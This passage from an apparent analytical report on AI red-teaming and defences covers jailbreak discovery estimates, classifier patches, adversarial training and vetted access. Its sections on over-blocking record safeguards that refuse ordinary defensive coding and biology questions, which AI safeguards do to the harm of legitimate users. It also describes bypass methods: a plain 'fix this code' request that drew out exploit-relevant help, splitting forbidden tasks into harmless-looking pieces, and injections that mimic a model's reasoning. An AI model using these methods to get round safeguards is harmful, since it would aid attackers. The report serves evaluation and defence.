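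Those 14 scenarios may be secure, or the services may be too weak to break them. Zhou and colleagues say that a negative result means only that a service didn't demonstrate the attack under the test conditions. The agents ran on small, older models (GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5), so I expect a skilled human to do better than 25%.

Three runs are also too few to show that a service can't break a scenario. A service that breaks a scenario one time in three will fail in all three runs about 30% of the time. Four scenarios were broken by a single service, each in only one run, so different services might well break them if the experiment were repeated. More runs would be affordable, since PyRIT's use of language models cost at most about two cents per run.

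### What the overlap between two teams shows

Known findings are more useful when two teams have tested the same model, because the number of weaknesses both teams found can help estimate how many neither found. Ecologists developed this method to count animals.

Ecologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back. The share of marked fish in a later catch is an estimate of the share of the lake's fish that they marked. The same method can estimate the total number of vulnerabilities from the results of two red teams. If one team finds n₁ vulnerabilities, the other finds n₂, and m are common to both, the estimated total is n₁n₂ / m.

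Suppose one red team finds 20 weaknesses in a model and another finds 15.

| Weaknesses found by both teams | Different weaknesses found so far | Estimated total | Estimated number still unfound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 23 | 20 × 15 / 12 = 25 | 2 |
| 3 | 32 | 20 × 15 / 3 = 100 | 68 |

If the two teams have 12 findings in common, the first team had already found 80% of the second team's 15. If the first team also found 80% of all the weaknesses, there are 25 in total, because it found 20. With only 3 findings in common, the same reasoning suggests that the first team found 20% of the weaknesses and that there are 100 in total. When a second team mostly repeats the first team's findings, the overlap is therefore evidence that few weaknesses remain to be found.

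That conclusion requires the teams' finds to be independent, meaning that the second team is no more likely to find a weakness the first team found than one it missed. Teams with similar tools don't meet this condition. Both may start from the same published jailbreaks, use the same model to write variations and miss any attack that model wouldn't generate. Their finds then overlap heavily because they search in the same places, and the estimated total is too low.

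Suppose the model has 100 weaknesses, but both tools can reach only the same 25. If one tool finds 20 of the 25 and the other finds 15, they will have about 12 in common by chance. The estimate is again 25, although 77 weaknesses remain unfound, because it covers only the weaknesses the tools can reach. Even separate teams have this problem to some extent, because both will tend to find the easier weaknesses.

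In the *GreyZone* study, PyRIT broke 15 scenarios and DeepTeam broke 12, all of which PyRIT also broke. The formula gives a total of 15 × 12 / 12 = 15, which would mean PyRIT had found every breakable scenario. The study's four services together broke 18, so the estimate is too low by at least three. The services weren't independent, since they all used GPT models to write their attacks.

The estimated total can also be too large if one team tests in English and the other in Chinese, because they will find few of the same vulnerabilities. The estimate is also unreliable if the developer patches the model between the two tests, because the second team can no longer find what the first one did.

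*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) tests capture-recapture against a known answer, which is rare. It used the method to estimate how many actions AI agents had taken when several logs were each incomplete. In the main live test, the 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 valid runs. Theodoro then simulated logs that tended to miss the same actions. In one case, a third log couldn't record certain actions, and the other two missed those actions only a fifth more often than they missed others. The interval then contained the true number just 19% of the time, but it was barely wider than before, so the error couldn't be detected from the result.

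Theodoro also found that the method fails if records don't match up exactly. In one set of simulations, the interval contained the true value 95% of the time with exact matching and 40% when the matching relied on what each action did. Matching is harder for red teams because jailbreaks have no unique identifiers. If two teams each report a role-play attack, someone has to decide whether both attacks exploit the same weakness. Counting different weaknesses as one makes the estimated total too small, but it can be too large if rewordings of one weakness are counted separately.

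A developer should therefore treat an estimate from similar tools as a minimum. A large overlap is most reassuring when the teams used different methods, such as human experts and an automated search. A small overlap between similar tools is a worse sign than the formula suggests, because their similarity should have increased the overlap.

### Scoring whether a finding is new

Measuring discovery directly requires deciding which findings are new. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score for this, in which experts rate each finding's novelty from 1 to 10 by comparing it with the attacks the tool started from, public benchmarks and known families of attack. They rate severity, breadth and reproducibility on the same scale.

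Wei and colleagues built an automated red-team tool and ran it on GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. It found 47 weaknesses, and 12 of them counted as novel. Human experts with the same number of queries found 12 weaknesses in all, and a tool that filled in known templates found 18.

The tool has a rule that forces its attacks to differ from one another. Without the rule, the number of weaknesses it found fell by a sixth, to 39, and the number of novel ones fell by half, to 6, because the attacks drifted towards variations on the same few ideas. A developer who looked only at the total would have underestimated how much worse the tool had become. When Wei and colleagues removed the limit on the number of attacks, the tool found only 5 more weaknesses, one of them novel, and was less than a quarter as efficient.

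The combined score gives severity a weight of 40% and novelty, breadth and reproducibility 20% each. A known attack with a novelty score of 1 and full marks on everything else would therefore get 8.2 out of 10, well above the high-severity threshold of 7. The public jailbreak of DeepSeek-V4-Pro might score about that. This weighting is sensible for deciding what to fix first, but a buyer who wants to know whether a tool can discover new attacks needs to see the novelty scores separately.

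A novelty score is also useful only to the extent that the findings it rates are valid. In one of Wei and colleagues' examples of data leakage, the model made up realistic personal details. Under the *GreyZone* standard, this would not count as a leak because no protected information reached anyone.

Jain and colleagues compared texts by computer, which takes less work than asking experts, and found that their attacks had little similarity to those in existing benchmarks. The scores were between 0.02 and 0.14, on a scale where 1 means the same direction in the comparison model's representation. But a known attack that has been reworded can also score low. Deciding whether two differently worded attacks exploit the same weakness still takes someone who understands why each works.

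## Patching with filters and retraining: what is blocked and what is lost

In June 2026 Moussouris wrote on Luta Security's site that the behaviour Amazon's researchers had drawn out of Fable 5 "cannot meaningfully be fixed", and that any attempt would only weaken the model for defence. She argued that the prompts had worked because they were defensive requests, and that Anthropic couldn't remove the ability they relied on without making the model worse at fixing bugs and checking patches. Willison (2026) agreed, arguing that security bugs are the most important kind for a coding model to fix.

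Anthropic had a patch by the end of the month. It stopped the reported technique almost completely but also caused some of the harm Moussouris had predicted.

### A filter around an unchanged model

Anthropic's patch added a new safety classifier, trained to recognise the behaviour in the Amazon report, and took nothing out of the model. The system sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic, the classifier stops the reported technique more than 99% of the time. When it doesn't, the model may give some information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. Anthropic also acknowledged that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

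The switch to Opus 4.8 may make little difference for the flaws in Amazon's test. Anthropic had found that Opus could identify the same flaws, so a user who asks for repairs will probably still get them, unless Opus's own safeguards block the request. The patch matters more for flaws that Fable can find and Opus can't, because both attackers and programmers who want to fix those flaws lose Fable's help.

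Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts the 99% figure is based on. Even if only one attempt in a hundred gets through, a persistent attacker would probably succeed eventually, though the blocked requests might alert the staff who monitor accounts.

### One technique and its variants

Anthropic says the classifier targets "the behavior described in the report", which is broader than one technique, but the company's figure covers only that technique. Many ordinary programming requests require a model to notice flaws, and a classifier trained on one kind of request may miss the others. A good score on known techniques can be a poor guide to other requests, as Fable 5 had already shown. The Hacker News (2026) reports that before release an outside tester tried 30 public jailbreak techniques on harmful single-message requests, and the model complied with none. Days later, a plain request to fix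 some code succeeded.

The praise from CAISI that Anthropic reported covered both the old and the new safeguards, so it doesn't show how much the patch added or whether the patch stops variants.

Tests of Fable 5.1 provide better evidence about variants, although that model has updated safeguards and a looser policy. In the system card of 1 September, Anthropic reports that Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get the model to reproduce exploits for publicly documented flaws, using more than 6,500 requests. The firm reported 11 possible breaks. In one, the model had found a flaw and patched it, much as Fable 5 had done for Amazon's researchers. Anthropic replied that its policy permits this.

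In the other ten sessions, the testers split the task into requests that each looked defensive or educational, and never showed the model the target or the overall aim. Six produced no working exploit. The other four did, but only because a second, less capable model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do as well without Fable's help, but doesn't report testing this. When the testers stated their aim openly, the safeguards blocked them.

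Gray Swan, another testing firm, used an automated attacker to test Fable 5.1 on 24 code files that each contained a known flaw. The attacker got the model to identify flaws and sometimes to write inputs that demonstrated them, but never to write a working exploit. So the safeguards worked fairly well at stopping the model from going on to exploit the flaws it found, but they didn't reliably detect a forbidden task when it was split into pieces.

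These results don't show how the July classifier would have performed against variants of "fix this code", because by September Anthropic had stopped trying to block the search for flaws in source code. It had already made the same change for Opus 5, a model with weaker hacking skills than Mythos 5. Both models still block searches for flaws in compiled binaries, which are programs in the form a computer runs. Attackers often have only the binary, while defenders usually have the source code. This distinction protects open-source software less, because attackers can read its source code too.

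Moussouris was therefore wrong if "fixed" means that a filter can stop one technique, but closer to right about the behaviour itself, because Anthropic blocked it for about two months and then permitted it in the model's next version.

### The cost to programmers

When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic said its safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Users were already complaining that the model was too restrictive, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. Anthropic didn't say how many more harmless requests the new classifier would block.

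Early evidence of disruption to harmless work is mainly complaints. The trade-press article *False Positives* describes cases in which Fable switched to Opus when asked to scan source code for unused lines. Programmers using C, C++ and Rust seemed to have the most trouble, and words such as "unsafe" or "hook" in a file could cause a block. "Unsafe" is an ordinary keyword in Rust, so a classifier that reacts to it will interrupt a lot of harmless work. *Fable's Return and Fallout* also reports complaints about restricted coding and blocked questions on basic biology. Complaints can't show how often harmless work is blocked, though, because people whose work goes smoothly rarely write about it.

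In July Moussouris said that her warning had come true. Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* points out that routine coding and debugging is the daily work of defence, and that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos. Anthropic's admission supports her claim that defenders have become slower, but neither she nor Anthropic measured by how much.

In *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic says users of its coding tool will see about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cyber safeguards, "relative to the previous safeguards on Fable 5". The post also says the new safeguards "block 60% fewer false positives than before". The figure is hard to interpret because these are different claims, since interventions include correct blocks as well as mistaken ones.

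The baseline for the 60% cut is unclear too. Suppose the safeguards intervened in 10 of every 1,000 coding sessions at launch, and the July patch doubled that to 20. A 60% cut from the July level would leave 8, which is 20% below the launch level. The system card compares Fable 5.1 with Fable 5 "at launch", but doesn't give the 60% figure as part of that comparison.

Part of the reduction in interventions comes from a looser policy. If Anthropic allows a request that it used to block on purpose, interventions fall even if the classifier is no better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. The looser policy can also reduce real mistakes, because a classifier that no longer has to block requests to find flaws can block fewer requests to fix them, which look similar.

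To measure how often its classifiers wrongly block defensive work, Anthropic sampled security-related sessions from Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5's, but more than those of Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Using sessions from other models was sensible, because people may stop sending Fable requests they expect it to block. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5 against an automated attacker that could make up to 400 calls and go back after a block. Anthropic therefore seems to have reduced the burden on defenders without making exploits much easier to get.

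Mistaken blocks also affect business. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of these interventions.

The loss also appears in benchmark scores. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so comparing them gives a rough measure of what the safeguards take away. On the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Some of the five-point gap may be chance, and some may come from security tasks that Anthropic means to block. The gap is still more informative than a count of interventions, because it accounts for the tasks that the weaker fallback model completed.

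### Why rare misuse makes filtering expensive

When harmful requests are rare, even an accurate classifier will block more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose a model receives a million requests and 100 of them are harmful. A classifier that detects 99% of harmful requests will catch 99 of them. If it also blocks 1% of harmless requests, it will block 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Fewer than 1% of the blocked requests will be harmful.

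If h is the share of requests that are harmful, d the share of harmful requests that the classifier detects, and f the false-positive rate, then the share of blocks that are correct is dh / (dh + f(1 − h)). When h is tiny, f matters far more than d. The table uses the same 100 harmful requests in a million and 99% detection rate.

| False-positive rate | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocked requests that are harmful |
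|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 17% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 50% |

Catching the last few harmful requests can mean blocking many more harmless ones. Raising detection from 99% to 99.9% would stop about one more harmful request in the million. If the developer does this by widening the safety margin and the false-positive rate rises from 1% to 2%, the classifier will block another 9,999 harmless requests. The change is worthwhile only if stopping one harmful request matters more than avoiding about 11,000 interruptions. That could well be true when the request is for help with a biological weapon, but it is hard to believe when the request is for a software flaw that Opus 4.8 can also find.

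Sending blocked requests to another model makes a mistaken block less disruptive, because the user still gets an answer. But the chance of a mistaken block grows over a long session. If each request has a 0.1% chance of being blocked by mistake, a coding session with 50 requests has about a 5% chance of at least one mistaken block. The same classifier can therefore have very different error rates per request and per session.

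### The biology revision

A developer can reduce false positives without giving up much protection if the classifier learns to separate harmless requests from harmful ones more accurately. Anthropic's revision of Fable 5's biology classifier in August 2026 is an example. The company had blocked almost all biology questions at launch because it judged that the model could substantially help someone develop a biological weapon.

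Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier. Anthropic reports that this reduced biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85% in its tests. Users can now ask about lab results, symptoms and school biology with far fewer interruptions. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, so professional researchers gained much less.

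The improvement was large partly because the first version blocked nearly a whole subject, which left many easy mistakes to correct. Later revisions will probably achieve less. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research content, but it doesn't publish detection rates from before and after the change. Without them, we can't rule out that the classifier also became slightly easier to bypass.

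### Constitutional Classifiers++

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, published by Anthropic in January 2026, covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but not hacking. An earlier version of the system refused 0.38% of real requests and added 23% to computing costs. The new version flagged 0.05% of real traffic to Sonnet 4.5 over a month.

The new system's first check is a probe of the model's internal activity, which takes almost no compute to run. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system then combined the two scores to decide whether to refuse. The first check can be overcautious without annoying users because the traffic it flags only gets a second check. Combining the scores also helps because the two classifiers tend to make different mistakes.

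People trying to break the system made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that got answers to more than five of eight dangerous test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Nobody found an attack that worked on all eight. The paper compares four designs.

| Design | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Real requests refused |
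|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 28 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with the probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The drop in refusal rate from 0.38% to 0.05% overstates the new design's improvement, because the previous generation refused only 0.073% of requests in this comparison. Two of the other designs also refused fewer requests than the final one. The clearest gain is in cost, while the gain in robustness is less certain because the counts are small. Even if the final system were no more robust than the previous generation, a result this good would happen by chance about 15% of the time.

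The red teams' attacks also made the model less competent. When researchers disguised questions from a hard science test in two of the ways that had fooled the older classifiers, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one disguise and 32% with the other. A filter can therefore reduce harm even when attackers get past it, if the method they use makes the model less competent. The prompt "Fix this code" involves no disguise, so it probably doesn't reduce the model's competence.

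The more a dangerous subject overlaps with ordinary work, the more harmless requests a filter will block for the same level of protection. Few people discuss nerve agents at work, but programmers deal with security flaws every day, so a cybersecurity filter is unlikely to have a refusal rate as low as 0.05%. Fable 5.1's cyber classifiers use the same two-stage design, yet they still block more defensive coding than Anthropic would like.

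### Training the model to resist

A developer can train the model itself on attacks instead of putting a filter around it. OpenAI did this on a large scale with GPT-Red, the attacking model mentioned earlier, which it trained at the same time as the models GPT-Red attacked (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026, *GPT-Red*).

Each round begins with an ordinary task for a defending model, such as searching the web or editing code. The attacker receives a goal, such as stealing a password, and may change one thing the defender will read, like a search result. It can test drafts on the defender and revise them before submitting a final version. Automatic checks reject attacks that a real outsider couldn't carry out. The defender then continues its task and encounters the attack while working.

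The attacker earns a reward if the attack succeeds. The defender earns one if it resists and also completes the original task, so it can't do well by ignoring everything it reads. Training then adjusts both models, so each faces a better opponent in the next round. With only one defender, the attacker tended to settle on a few tricks, so the researchers used many defenders with different weaknesses.

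OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. One kind of attack imitates the model's reasoning so that the model treats the attacker's text as its own earlier thoughts. In a test of these attacks, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. When GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 in scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection contest, fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded. GPT-5.6 also withstood every attack human contestants had written for that contest.

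The human attacks were a weak test because they were a fixed list of old ones. Most of the other attacks came from GPT-Red, whose style GPT-5.6 had learned to resist. To make the test harder, Wallace and colleagues kept the strongest attacks and some entire types of task out of training. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89% of attacks in these held-out tests. They also note that GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks and on attacks spread over several messages, so the results are most informative about indirect injection.

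It is unclear whether the training made GPT-5.6 less useful. Wallace and colleagues write that the model should keep its general capabilities and that they built tests for excessive refusal, but the paper gives no results for either. Rewarding the defender for finishing its task prevents the most obvious loss of usefulness, but subtler losses could remain. For example, a user may ask an agent to follow the instructions in a file, and a model trained to distrust instructions in files might ignore them.

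This kind of training suits injections better than the Amazon bypass. In an injection, the user wants the model to ignore the attacker and finish the task, so the safe behaviour is mostly also the useful one. When someone asks for a repair, the attacker and the defender want the same output. Training a model not to produce it would harm both, as Moussouris argued about removing the ability.

### How defences change ordinary answers

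Counting blocked requests can miss some of a defence's drawbacks. Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Gandalf the Red*, using an online game run by the security company Lakera in which players try to make a language model reveal a password. In late 2024, the researchers randomly assigned players to different models and collected about 280,000 prompts from more than 15,000 people. The defences included instructions in the system prompt, a word filter, and a second call to a language model that checked for malicious behaviour.

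To measure how the defences affected normal users, the researchers sent the defended models 1,000 ordinary prompts and 60 borderline ones, which were legitimate but written to resemble attacks. For most defences, the share of requests that got through differed greatly between the two sets. A company that tests its filter only on general conversation could therefore conclude that the filter is harmless, even if it blocks many of the questions an IT support desk needs to ask.

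Instructions in the system prompt also changed answers that weren't blocked. A model told at length to protect the password gave noticeably shorter answers to unrelated questions than an undefended model did, and the content of the answers differed too. Shorter answers aren't always worse, and the models tested (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini) are now old. But a developer who counts only refusals would not notice such a change.

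Pfister and colleagues propose choosing a defence by the score V = (1 − λ)Q + λR, where Q is the share of attackers who fail and R is the share of normal sessions that finish without a block. The developer must choose and state λ, a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how much they care about normal users. Suppose a strict defence stops 95% of attackers and lets 90% of normal sessions finish, while a lenient one stops 85% and lets 99% finish. The strict defence scores higher if λ is below about 0.53, and the lenient one scores higher if λ is above that.

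Combining defences made the game much harder, and only 3% to 6% of the players who reached the level with all the defences beat it, depending on the kind of application. The defences caught different attacks, and only 14.5% of attacks were blocked by all three main defences. Ending a session after three suspicious messages stopped 75% of the attacks that had got past every defence. Each of these measures can also stop more legitimate users, especially those whose work looks suspicious, such as a programmer who fixes security flaws all day and would quickly reach the three-message limit.

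### What a patch report should state

A developer who announces a patch should report how it performs against variants of the attack. Testers who know about the patch and have seen it work should write these variants, and the report should give the number of attempts as well as the success rate.

The developer should report the false-positive rate before and after the patch, measured on the same sample of requests and under the same policy. If the policy changes too, the developer should report the effect of that change separately. The sample should include requests from people whose work resembles an attack, since an average over all users will hide what happens to them. Reporting rates per request and per session would allow comparisons between companies.

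The third measure is performance on legitimate tasks with the safeguards on, including tasks that a fallback model completes. Anthropic can measure this easily because it has the same model with and without Fable's safeguards. For a model patched by training, the developer would compare versions trained with and without the attacks.

None of the patches in the table comes with all three.

| Patch | Variants | False positives | Legitimate tasks |
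|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 cyber classifier, July 2026 | Figure only for the original technique | Higher, but no rate | No figures |
| Fable 5 biology classifier, August 2026 | No figures | About 85% fewer switches to a weaker model | Examples of permitted uses, no scores |
| Fable 5.1 cyber safeguards, September 2026 | Outside testers tried split-up tasks | About 60% fewer interventions, partly because of a new policy | Benchmark scores with safeguards on |
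| *Constitutional Classifiers++*, January 2026 | 1,736 hours of new attacks | 0.05% of real requests refused | No scores |
| GPT-5.6 trained against GPT-Red, July 2026 | New attacks, some of kinds kept out of training | Tests built, no results in the paper | No results in the paper |

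## Restricting access, knowledge or permissions instead of requests

A filter can't separate an attacker from a defender when both send the same request with the same code. A developer can rely less on filters by checking who the user is, training a model that lacks the dangerous skill, or limiting what the model can do with its tools.

### Vetted access

Under vetted access, a company gives verified users the same model as the public, but with fewer restrictions. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes a pilot of this kind, which began in February.

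Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to roughly 50 organisations in April 2026, under Project Glasswing, and on 2 June announced about 150 more, based in more than 15 countries. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company chose organisations where a compromise of their code would be catastrophic, and estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. When the government first let Mythos 5 return after the June export order, roughly 100 companies and federal agencies could use it, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*.

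Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that in October Anthropic merged Glasswing with an older scheme for security professionals. The current rules are in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, and every tier includes Mythos 5.1 and 5.2. OpenAI now calls its programme Daybreak.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether reported flaws are real | Individuals and organisations |
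| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations, up to 75 users each |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations, up to 25 users each |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Code review, malware analysis, testing patches | Individuals and organisations |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Advanced security assessments, controlled vulnerability research | Organisations |

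Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand has slowed the Red Team reviews.

OpenAI began with a broader policy. In April it planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams who passed its checks, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). It has been stricter with its newer models. Daybreak Blue loosens the safeguards on GPT-6 Sol, but GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the user has Daybreak Red. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model OpenAI released in November, requires approval in addition to Daybreak Red. The two companies' policies have become more similar, since Anthropic has opened Mythos to individuals while OpenAI has reserved its strongest hacking tools for organisations.

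The difference between access tiers can be very large. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test of how often models answer advanced requests, such as requests for exploit chains. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2.0% for users with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available with Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. Blue removes the filters around Sol but not its refusal training, so refusal training alone blocked nearly all the requests in this test. The test provides little evidence about the everyday defensive work that Blue is meant for.

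Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) reports that Glasswing helped vetted users uncover more than 100,000 flaws. But Anthropic (2026) conceded in October that it had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. In June it had described the bottleneck as verifying, disclosing and patching flaws, and access to a stronger model only partly helps with that.

### Small defenders

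Moussouris objected in July that most organisations would never qualify for Mythos. Anthropic's own estimate supported this objection. When the company had about 200 partners, it wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need advanced cyber tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) raises the related concern that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools.

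The October rules address much of this. An independent researcher with a paid plan and a government photo ID can now apply for Defense Access and use Mythos for defensive work. Neither company publishes how many applicants it has approved, so we can't tell how open the programmes are in practice.

Both companies restrict offensive work to organisations, so freelance penetration testers remain excluded. A small testing firm without an industry accreditation or similar proof can apply to Anthropic if it has been registered for a year, employs two certified testers and can show recent client work. These rules exclude criminals who register a company to get access, but also skilled testers who have just started one.

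Many small organisations have no security staff who could use the access. A clinic, for example, is more likely to pay an outside firm, which needs separate approval from Anthropic to use the model for clients. The firm's own staff must operate the model and review the results before the client receives them. OpenAI doesn't allow firms to use Daybreak in services for customers, and refers those that want to do so to a partner programme.

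The companies have also tried to help defenders who never apply. Anthropic offers open-source projects free scans by its strongest models, and OpenAI's *Daybreak* page advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders. Anthropic has put Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a product that scans code. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits* explains that users receive only certain outputs, such as a vulnerability or a patch, and that a person must approve each fix.

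A scanner suits a small organisation better than an unrestricted model does, because the staff don't need to know what to ask. The scanner also gives an attacker less help exploiting flaws. But an attacker who managed to scan someone else's code would still learn where that code's flaws are.

### Stolen accounts

A thief who takes over a vetted account doesn't need a jailbreak. Admitting more small defenders makes account security more important, because each new account is another that could be stolen. Suppose, for illustration, that each account has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being stolen in a year. With 200 accounts, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. With 10,000 accounts, a theft is almost certain and the expected number is ten.

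OpenAI requires individual Daybreak users to have a physical security key, and it disables sign-in by password, email code or text message. Anthropic requires the digital keys that software uses for Defense Access to expire within seven days. From 15 December it will ban long-lived keys and require a login method that resists phishing. It also retains most users' data to look for misuse.

These measures work well against a thief who tricks someone into revealing a password. They do less against malware on a computer where the user is already signed in, or against a dishonest employee. Anthropic requires background checks and organisation-controlled devices, which reduce both risks, for Red Team Access but not for Defense Access.

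An attacker might also hijack a vetted user's agent through indirect prompt injection. Security staff often ask models to analyse hostile files, an obvious place to hide instructions, and the models offered to vetted users are less likely to refuse a dangerous action. OpenAI acknowledges that reduced safeguards carry extra risks, and advises customers to keep such agents away from sensitive production systems and the open internet.

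### Nationality rules

In June, Anthropic shut both models down for everyone because it couldn't tell which users were foreign nationals. Vetting only partly solves this problem. Anthropic accepts driving licences as proof of identity, though they usually don't show nationality, and an approved organisation can add employees without a new application.

The published eligibility rules don't mention nationality. But Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government, so whether a foreign bank can test its own payment system at that tier depends partly on American officials.

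The case for such control is that a hostile state could set up a plausible company or recruit someone inside a real one. But foreign hospitals and power companies often run the same software as American ones, and attackers can turn to foreign models that no US rule restricts. Reviewing organisations is a better compromise than banning nationalities, because reviewers can consider what an applicant does and how well it protects its accounts.

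### Removing the knowledge

If a model lacks a skill, an attacker can't draw it out by rewording a request or stealing an account. Developers have tried to achieve this by filtering dangerous material out of the training data, and by altering a finished model so that it loses what it learned from such material, which researchers call unlearning.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, tested unlearning on hazardous biology and cybersecurity. Their method disrupts a model's internal activity on hazardous text and tries to preserve it on ordinary text. They applied it to Zephyr-7B, a small open model, and measured the results with multiple-choice questions, on which guessing scores 25%.

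| Test | Before unlearning | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 64% | 31% |
| Hazardous cybersecurity | 44% | 28% |
| General knowledge | 58% | 57% |

The general score, an average over 57 subjects, barely changed, but scores on two of those subjects, virology and computer security, fell sharply. The method had therefore also removed legitimate knowledge close to its targets.

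Much of the hazardous knowledge was also still in the model. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki and colleagues (2024) recovered most of it by training the model further on ten unrelated examples. An attacker must be able to retrain the model to do this, so the attack mainly threatens models whose weights anyone can download.

The effects of filtering training data last longer, because the model never learns the material. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing text related to biological threats from their training data. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text, and the researchers found no loss in unrelated skills. However, the models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt.

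Filters can also remove individual tokens instead of whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Token filtering reduced medical skill as much as document filtering did, with less damage to the skills they wanted to keep. In their largest models, reaching a given level of medical skill took about 7,000 times as much computing as it would have without the filter. Those models were still far smaller than Fable, so it is uncertain whether token filtering would be as precise at its scale.

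### Why hacking is harder to remove

Building a biological weapon requires facts that most people never need, such as how to make a particular pathogen more dangerous, and a developer can identify many of the documents that contain them. Finding a software flaw, however, depends much more on understanding ordinary code.

To safely write a function that copies a user's text into a fixed amount of memory, a programmer first checks the text's length, because text that is too long would overwrite whatever is stored next. Someone looking for flaws looks for places where that check is missing. A model that had never learned why the check matters would write unsafe programs.

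The weakness that O'Brien and colleagues found is also worse for software. Their models could use dangerous facts supplied in the prompt, and a user looking for a flaw normally supplies the code that contains it, so the model doesn't need to remember anything about that program.

Scores from Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page show coding and cybersecurity improving together. Fable and Mythos models with the same number share a row because they differ only in their safeguards. The models ran with safeguards on for the coding scores and with looser safeguards or none for the cybersecurity scores.

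| Model | Coding (FrontierCode 2.0) | Cybersecurity (CyScenarioBench) |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 / Mythos 5.1 | 32.4% | 61.7% |
| Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 67.6% |
| Fable 5.2 / Mythos 5.2 | 49.1% | 76.3% |

Three models are too few to prove that the skills can't be separated, and newer models tend to be better at most things. Still, Opus 5.5 is a general-purpose model that anyone can use, and without its safeguards it outscored a model that Anthropic reserved for vetted organisations.

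OpenAI's results support the same conclusion. The company gave GPT-5.6-Cyber extra training in finding and exploiting flaws, but the general-purpose Sol model still did better on ExploitBench under the standard limits. Sol also did better on a test of finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributes to the Cyber model's shorter reports. Sol had evidently acquired much of the skill without the specialised training.

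When Anthropic released Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it said it had experimented during training with selectively reducing the model's cyber skill. Opus 4.7 could still usually complete the offensive tasks that Anthropic later gave to testers of Fable's safeguards. Without a normally trained version to compare it with, outsiders can't tell how much the attempt reduced the model's cyber skill or its coding ability.

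Writing exploits may be easier to separate from other abilities than finding flaws, since it relies on specialised techniques for defeating a system's protections. In the Windows tests by Xiao and colleagues, Opus 4.8 could trigger nearly as many flaws as Mythos Preview but couldn't turn any of them into full control of the machine. The two models also differ in general ability, so this gap doesn't show that a developer could remove only the ability to write exploits. The gap does make exploit writing a more promising target for data filtering than the kind of code repair that Amazon tested.

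### Limiting what an agent may do

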